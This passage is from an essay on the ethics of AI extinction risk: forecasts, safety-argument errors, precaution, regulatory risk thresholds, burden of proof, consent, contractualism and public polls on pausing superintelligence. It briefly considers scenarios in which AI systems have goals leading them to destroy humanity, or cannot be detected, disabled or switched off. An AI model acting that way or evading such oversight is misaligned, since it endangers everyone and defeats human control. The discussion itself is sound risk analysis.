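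The forecast has raised her estimate by about two hours. Taken literally, the forecast would justify almost any risk from AI, but the corrected benefit is well short of the ten months needed to justify a 2% risk. A more modest claim can count for far more if the evidence for it is good. If careful trials had instead shown a gain of one year, give or take a tenth of a year, her estimate would have risen to 0.98 years, which is enough to justify the risk.

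The correction depends heavily on the prior. Under a bell curve centred on half a year, a gain of 1,000 years is practically impossible, so no vague forecast could make it credible. But a few technologies, such as the smallpox vaccine, have done vastly more good than most. Suppose the voter instead begins with a 1% chance that AI will add 1,000 years and a 99% chance that it will add half a year. Her expected gain is then 10.5 years before she reads the forecast. If the forecast is twice as likely to appear when the large gain is real as when it isn't, reading it raises her expected gain to about 20 years. The formula is still a good defence against Pascal's mugger, whose promises deserve less belief as they grow, but it can't establish whether AI is more like the mugger or the vaccine. Karnofsky later made the risks of AI a main focus of his work.

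Extremely small estimates of risk need correcting in the opposite direction. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), partly in response to calculations that a new particle collider could not destroy the Earth. A calculation might contain a mistake, so the total risk is

(chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed).

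Suppose an AI company calculates that a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone. Suppose also that one such argument in 1,000 is seriously flawed, and that the risk in those cases is 1 in 100. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure, so making the calculation more precise would hardly matter. Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction.

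Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, so forecasters who allow for this chance must again guess. When the calculated risk is one in a billion, a rough guess is enough, because any plausible chance of error is far larger. A company could make its claim more credible by offering several arguments that rely on different assumptions, since all of them would have to be wrong for the claim to lose its support.

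Doubt about an argument for a large risk has a much smaller effect. If an argument for a 20% risk has a 50% chance of being worthless, and the risk would be 0.1% without it, the overall risk is still about 10%. A sceptic who thought there was no other source of risk would have to be 99.95% sure the argument was wrong to bring the risk down to 1 in 10,000. The risk is therefore not negligible just because the case for it is speculative.

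### Precaution and the worst case

Some decision rules, most famously the precautionary principle, don't require an exact probability. Governments adopted a mild form of this principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage to the environment. Applied to AI, the principle would let a government require safety tests before anyone had proved that AI was dangerous, but the government would need another way to decide how much to spend on them.

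Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require people to prove that an activity is safe before they begin it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this principle forbids every option, because precautions can be dangerous too. Releasing an AI might kill people, but so might delaying one that could cure their diseases. People who think the principle clearly favours one option have usually overlooked the dangers of the other.

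Sunstein is more sympathetic to a narrower rule, maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. In *Maximin* (2020) he calls it a terrible idea for most regulation, since it would sacrifice any benefit to avoid the slightest chance of something worse. But he thinks it can make sense when the worst outcome is catastrophic, regulators can't assign probabilities at all, and avoiding the catastrophe doesn't mean giving up too much.

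For example, suppose one design for an AI would add ten years to everyone's life but might kill everyone, and another would add nine years with no such risk. If nobody can say how likely the first design is to kill everyone, it is reasonable to give up the extra year for safety. The choice is harder if the safe option is to build no advanced AI, because people might then lose a cure for ageing. Sunstein warns regulators about giving up "miracles", unlikely or uncertain outcomes that would be extraordinarily good. His defence of maximin therefore supports AI safeguards that sacrifice few benefits much more clearly than it supports a permanent ban.

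Like Kelly's rule, maximin can't choose between options that could all end in extinction, so someone who follows it strictly has no reason to prefer a ban on AI while a pandemic or a nuclear war remains possible. She could ignore those dangers because they seem less likely than an AI disaster, but then she would be using probabilities after all.

### Fixed limits on risk

Safety regulators in other industries often set a limit on risk in advance, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those two limits, the usual rule is to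 keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

A 2% risk of extinction is 200 times the higher nuclear limit. Even a much smaller risk would be hard to accept if it applied to everyone. If AI exposed all eight billion people to a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death, the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year.

Regulators often set stricter limits on the probability of accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limit ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the country and industry. If the most lenient of these were tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for extinction would be about 1 in 8 trillion per year. No company could show that its AI met such a limit, because the chance of a mistake in its safety argument would be far greater than that. Anyone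 who wants a usable limit for AI therefore has to choose a looser one and defend it, perhaps by pointing to the benefits.

Koessler and colleagues think companies should make that choice openly. A company that releases a powerful model accepts some level of risk, whether or not it names a figure. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for the company to see an estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. It also lets the company compare dangers, so that it doesn't spend heavily on a small one while neglecting a larger one.

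They don't want a risk limit to settle decisions on its own, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable and companies have an incentive to produce low ones. For now, they recommend using it to help set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Suppose a company will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 increase in the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. If it thinks 20 groups a year might attempt one, its model may raise each group's chance of success by no more than about 1 in 200,000. The company then works out what abilities would give a group that much help, and tests the model for them. The estimate of 20 groups may be badly wrong, but tests of what a model can do are more reliable than a direct estimate of how many people it will kill.

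By mid-2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies based on capability thresholds. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable, but they didn't have to use probabilities. Regulators began with computing power, which is easier to measure. The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a possible systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An American executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

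Under later rules, companies explain the limits they set on risk. A 2025 European code of practice commits the companies that sign it to defining levels of risk and justifying which levels they accept. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. That includes the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Neither the code nor the law sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, so the companies still decide that themselves.

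Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to letting AI companies set the limits on risk. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose each person to at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, with a design target of 1 in 100 million. But he thought that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set limits, though they want companies to start experimenting with them without waiting for regulators.

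### Who has to prove what

People who agree on a limit can still disagree about who must show whether AI exceeds it. Häggström thinks developers should prove that each new model is safe enough. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on people who want to restrict AI, because those people are asking the state to limit others' freedom. Existing law supports both approaches. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, but a software company can usually release a program without prior approval.

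In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne try to shift the burden of proof to people who doubt the danger by asking them how humanity will survive. They consider four ways it could. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If powerful AI does arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system with goals that would lead it to do so. Disaster requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed, the risk is about 6%.

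Cappelen and colleagues argue that ruling out any significant risk would take unreasonable confidence in these stories. They are right about very small risks. For the risk to fall below one in a million, each safeguard would need about a 97% chance of working even after the others had failed. But a 68% chance for each, which an optimist might reasonably believe, is enough to bring the risk down to 1%. Since their definition of disaster also includes near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, the chance of extinction alone would be lower.

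Who bears the burden of proof matters so much because neither side can meet a strict standard. Developers can't prove that the risk is below one in a million, and opponents can't prove that it is above 1%. A strict standard therefore amounts to a ban if developers must prove safety, and to permission to continue if opponents must prove danger.

A fairer standard would demand more evidence for decisions that have serious downsides or are hard to reverse. A government would need little evidence to require safety tests, more for a one-year pause and much more for a permanent ban. A developer would need strong evidence before releasing a system that nobody could later switch off. People would still disagree about a long pause. Its supporters could say that a government can end a pause but nobody can undo extinction. Its opponents could reply that any deaths AI might have prevented during the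 pause are also irreversible.

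## Consent to a risk imposed on everyone

A developer who could prove that its new AI had only a 1% chance of killing everyone would still be risking other people's lives. Häggström describes a taxi driver who wants to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, but who at least asks his passengers first and lets them say no. He compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release GPT-5. Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people he might be endangering.

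Häggström points out two other differences. The passengers know the odds, but nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model. The stakes are also far larger, since a model could do much more good than saving five minutes and could kill many more than four people. He thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty than the driver to hold back. The size of the stakes is the weakest of the three reasons, because a passenger who won't risk her life to save five minutes might risk it for another thousand years of life, though she would still expect the driver to ask first.

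People knowingly took such a chance once before, with the first nuclear test in July 1945. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, though their report still recommended more work. The project was secret, so nobody could ask the public for consent.

### A right against risk

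Many people think that exposing someone to a serious risk of death without her permission wrongs her, even if she can expect to gain from it. In medical ethics, likewise, a surgeon who operates on a competent patient against her will wrongs her, even if the operation improves her chances of survival and succeeds.

Bostrom's comparison of AI with risky surgery leaves out consent. In his example the patient decides whether to have the operation, but most people have no say over AI. Häggström complains that Bostrom writes "not a word about consent", which he thinks suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". This criticism is a little harsh, because Bostrom asks which launch date would be best for people, not who should choose it. But a surgeon still needs the patient's permission, even when the operation is in the patient's interest.

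Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, writes that many philosophers accept a right not to have others subject us to a risk of harm, but that attempts to define this right face notorious puzzles. In 1974 Robert Nozick posed one of them by asking how slight a probability of harm is enough to violate someone's rights. If any probability is enough, nobody may drive a car in a town where other people live. Setting a minimum probability would avoid this result, but Nozick objects, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, that people who believe in rights usually think stealing even a penny violates them. They therefore have no minimum for harms that are certain, and no obvious basis for one when harms are only probable.

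In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests starting from each person's right not to be put at risk by others. Other considerations can sometimes override this right, but anyone who wants to impose a risk must explain why the case is an exception. He uses a gas leak at a factory to show what a sum of expected deaths can miss. The manager can send in a repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 0.1% risk of death each. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of ten. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put nearly all the danger on one man.

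Extinction doesn't raise that problem, since it would kill the founder of an AI company along with everyone else. But the founder chose the risk and may become extremely rich if all goes well. Hansson thinks it matters morally whether a person seeking a fortune risks his own life or someone else's, and an AI founder risks both.

### Justifying a risk to each person

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is a theory of what people owe one another that doesn't depend on actual agreement. It holds that an act is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on her own behalf, so small benefits to many people can't add up to outweigh a grave loss to one. A contractualist would therefore save one person's life rather than spare any number of people a mild headache.

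Contractualists disagree about what counts as a loss when the outcome is uncertain. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the dispute with an example from Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The first saves them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.

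Frick judges the vaccines by each child's prospects beforehand, an approach called ex ante contractualism. If a healthy life is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, then the first vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the second 9.99. Any guardian who cared only about their own child would choose the second, so Frick concludes that it is justifiable to every child. The opposing approach, ex post contractualism, judges the vaccines by the losses that result. It favours the first vaccine, because about 1,000 children will die if they all get the second, and each of those children will lose far more than the use of a leg.

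Suppose an AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone and otherwise adds ten years to each life. Frick's contractualist approach favours building it, because everyone's life expectancy rises. It reaches the same conclusion as expected-value calculation here, which may surprise people who dislike such calculation. It also leaves out some of the strongest reasons for caution, since the end of humanity is not a loss to any particular person beyond her own death, and people who never exist can't object.

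Judging by the losses that result can lead to the opposite verdict. If the AI kills everyone, a child with 80 years left loses all of them, whereas if nobody builds it, no one misses out on more than ten years. But the AI will probably kill nobody, while the second vaccine was practically certain to kill somebody. Rüger, who prefers an amended ex post approach, thinks contractualists should consider how likely the losses are. The child would then be objecting to a 2% chance of losing 80 years, which seems weaker than the objection to missing ten years that AI would very probably have provided.

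Taking likelihood into account can make the ex post approach more favourable to AI than Frick's. Suppose a disease will kill 1% of people, and an AI would eliminate it but has a 2% chance of killing everyone. Without the AI, 80 million people are certain to die, while with it there is a 98% chance that nobody does, so an ex post approach that considers likely losses would favour building it. Frick's approach surely gives the better answer by rejecting the AI, because it doubles every person's risk of death.

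His approach has trouble with other cases. Bostrom's critics imagined a plan that was certain to kill most people and would give the rest 1,400 years of life. If the plan killed 90% of humanity, chosen by lottery, everyone's life expectancy beforehand would be 140 years, more than anyone has now. If only people's prospects beforehand matter, the lottery is justifiable to each person, including the 7.2 billion who would die.

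Rüger makes a similar objection with a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either shoot the one hostage whose box can't stop a bullet or fire at the other 25, who would survive with permanent scars. If everyone knows that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box, and all of them have better prospects if the villain shoots it. On the same scale as before, with a scarred life worth 9.5, each hostage's expected value is 9.62 if he shoots the weak box and 9.52 if he fires at the others. Frick would therefore have to let one person die to spare 25 others from scars, which is the kind of trade contractualism is supposed to rule out. Extinction would leave no survivors to benefit from other people's deaths, so this objection applies more to AI disasters that would kill some people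 and enrich others.

Neither approach requires anyone to ask the people at risk. The Australians who refused 20 more years of life at a 1% risk of catastrophe might accept that the offer improved their prospects and still resent a company that went ahead without their consent.

### Giving everyone a veto

Asking people is hard when a decision affects everyone. If nobody may impose a risk without actual consent, you can stop me driving in your town, and I can stop you heating your house with coal because the smoke might harm me. Hansson predicts that people would constantly block one another, in what he calls "a society of stalemates". Unanimous consent is unattainable for AI, because if only one in a million of the world's 8 billion people refused, there would be 8,000 vetoes.

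Häggström accepts this objection. He thinks the nearest parallel to AI is geoengineering (deliberately changing the Earth's climate), which would also affect almost everyone. Giving each person a veto would have prevented much of the technological progress that made people rich. But Hansson argues that anything weaker than a veto isn't informed consent, because people couldn't opt out. Häggström concludes that the medical idea of consent doesn't suit projects of this size.

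Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to if they didn't know who they would be. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position in society as good as possible. The economist John Harsanyi assumed they had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position and concluded that they would maximise expected utility. So imagined consent won't settle the argument about AI, because the imagined people would first have to agree on how to deal with risk.

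Hansson proposes a rule between giving everyone a veto and simply comparing total risks with total benefits. People may expose someone to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". Drivers endanger one another, but all of them may drive. You may live near a factory whose products you never buy and buy products made near someone else's home. Hansson requires the system to be equitable because it could otherwise give one class nearly all the benefits and another nearly all the dangerous work, as long as the second class was slightly better off than it would be outside society.

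This rule doesn't forbid advanced AI, but developers would have to show more than that its total expected benefits exceed its total risks. They would have to show that a farmer in Malawi, for example, could expect enough from AI to outweigh her own risk, and that she would get a fair share of what it produced. Hoping that cures will eventually reach her isn't enough if nobody has arranged to pay for them. Driving is justified because drivers impose similar risks on each other, but that justification doesn't apply here, since she has no comparable power to endanger the people who run AI companies.

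### Inventors who never asked

In 2023, people asked who had given OpenAI and Google the right to release language models. Aaronson responded by asking who had given earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power, cars, radio and the internet. All of these caused enormous upheavals, and their inventors released them without holding a vote. He also asked what right anyone had to take language models away now that people had seen what they could do.

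The printing press and the car were introduced without everyone's consent, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks that every important invention needs the world's permission. The reply is weaker when the danger is extinction. People gained some say over cars through driving tests, speed limits and seatbelts, although these came too late for the early victims. Nobody could regulate a technology after it had killed everyone. The Manhattan Project is a closer precedent than the printing press. Its scientists considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere before they went ahead with the first test, and few people would cite that gamble as a model.

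Aaronson's question about taking AI away applies more strongly to products that people already use. A ban on more powerful systems would let people keep today's chatbots, but it could deprive them of medicines they would otherwise have had.

### People who can't wait

The people exposed to the risks of AI haven't consented to a ban either. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Many of them can't wait for a safer launch, while someone young, healthy and comfortable can, and should usually prefer a later date. Bostrom adds that policies often give extra weight to the interests of the worst-off, which in his view would favour launching sooner.

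Frick's contractualism supports the dying even more strongly. In another of his examples, a miner called Jones will die unless his employers pay for a rescue. With the same money they could cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because no other miner has a claim as strong as his.

Suppose that one more month of testing would cut the risk of extinction from AI from 2% to 1%. About five million people will die in that month, and if AI could have saved them, each of them is in Jones's position. Everyone else would gain only a one-point reduction in risk from the wait. The rule that saved Jones therefore implies that the company should launch at once, although waiting would save 80 million lives on average. Rüger reports that Frick himself thinks his view goes too far in a case with 1,000 other miners and 20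 expected deaths, where he would also consider the total loss of life. This concession is sensible, but it brings back the adding up of lives that contractualists wanted to avoid.

Opponents of the gamble can answer that putting people in danger is different from failing to rescue them. A dying woman may accept a treatment that will probably kill her, but her need doesn't entitle her doctor to use one with a 2% chance of killing everyone else in the city. This seems right, but a ban goes further than failing to rescue people, because it uses the law to stop those who want to help them. A government that does this owes the dying an explanation too.

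### Consent from a majority

Häggström wrote in 2026 that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a complete prohibition, which even he might find "a bit much". He would settle for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population". In his earlier paper he called for elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters understood it, and said there had been none. He wants people to have this say even if AI turns out to be safe, because success would transform work and every other part of society.

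A majority vote would still expose the minority to a risk they had rejected. Children, who have the most years to lose, couldn't vote. But democracies already decide on wars and nuclear power this way, and people who lose a vote have at least had a say. Rights can also limit what a majority may do. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, considers extinction by AI under the right to life in international law, which it treats as the core right from which the others derive. It also accepts that AI can serve human rights, for instance by helping to control disease outbreaks.

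In October 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* says companies are pursuing dangerous technology without "broad public consent". The ban would stay until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". Because both conditions must hold, the public couldn't vote to accept a danger that scientists still considered serious. The statement doesn't specify whose agreement would count or how large a majority would be needed.

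Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it would also pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Sanders complaining that the public has had "virtually no input" into AI. But a permanent ban would also deny later generations a say, unless they repealed it. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more government oversight of AI. He told the United Nations that month, "We will only encourage superintelligence,"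 according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

### What the polls say

Polls since 2023 have found most Americans wary of superintelligence. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports a September 2023 poll in which 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent it. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* cites polling by the organisers of the 2025 statement, in which 64% agreed with the statement's position and 5% supported the status quo. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters in which 68% supported the bill, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it.

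Support is lower when the question mentions what people might give up. In Politico's September 2026 poll, respondents chose between pausing the development of more powerful models and continuing for the sake of large benefits to humanity. In the United States, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. This poll and the one on the bill used different samples, so the wording may not explain the whole 20-point gap between them. But CBS News also found that most Americans think their country must develop AI faster than China, which is hard to combine with a long pause.

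Americans agree more about the pace of development. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports an October 2026 poll in which 64% said development was too fast and only 8% said it was too slow. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, describes another poll that month, in which 57% thought AI was bad for society but 50% thought it was good for them personally. The second figure is more relevant to contractualism, which is concerned with each person's own prospects. Almost as many people, 49%, said AI was bad for them, though they were presumably thinking of the AI they already knew.

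None of these answers is informed consent or informed refusal, because survey respondents have seldom studied the subject. They also disagree so widely about the danger that two people who both agreed to go ahead could have very different risks in mind. The Politico poll surveyed over 2,000 people in each of six countries, the United States, Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. According to IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), an average of 12% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, while between 22% and 33% in each country saw very little risk or none.

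Across the six countries, between 45% and 51% of respondents favoured a pause and between 31% and 40% favoured continuing. Häggström believes AI companies need the support of a solid majority before they may proceed, and they don't have it in any of these countries. But no country has a solid majority for a pause either, so the companies could continue under a rule that let them proceed until a solid majority objected. The polls didn't ask respondents which side should need the majority.

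The six countries also contain less than a tenth of the world's people. Americans elected the president who wants to encourage superintelligence, and they could elect a Congress that bans it. Either policy would affect everyone in the world, about 96% of whom can't vote in American elections.
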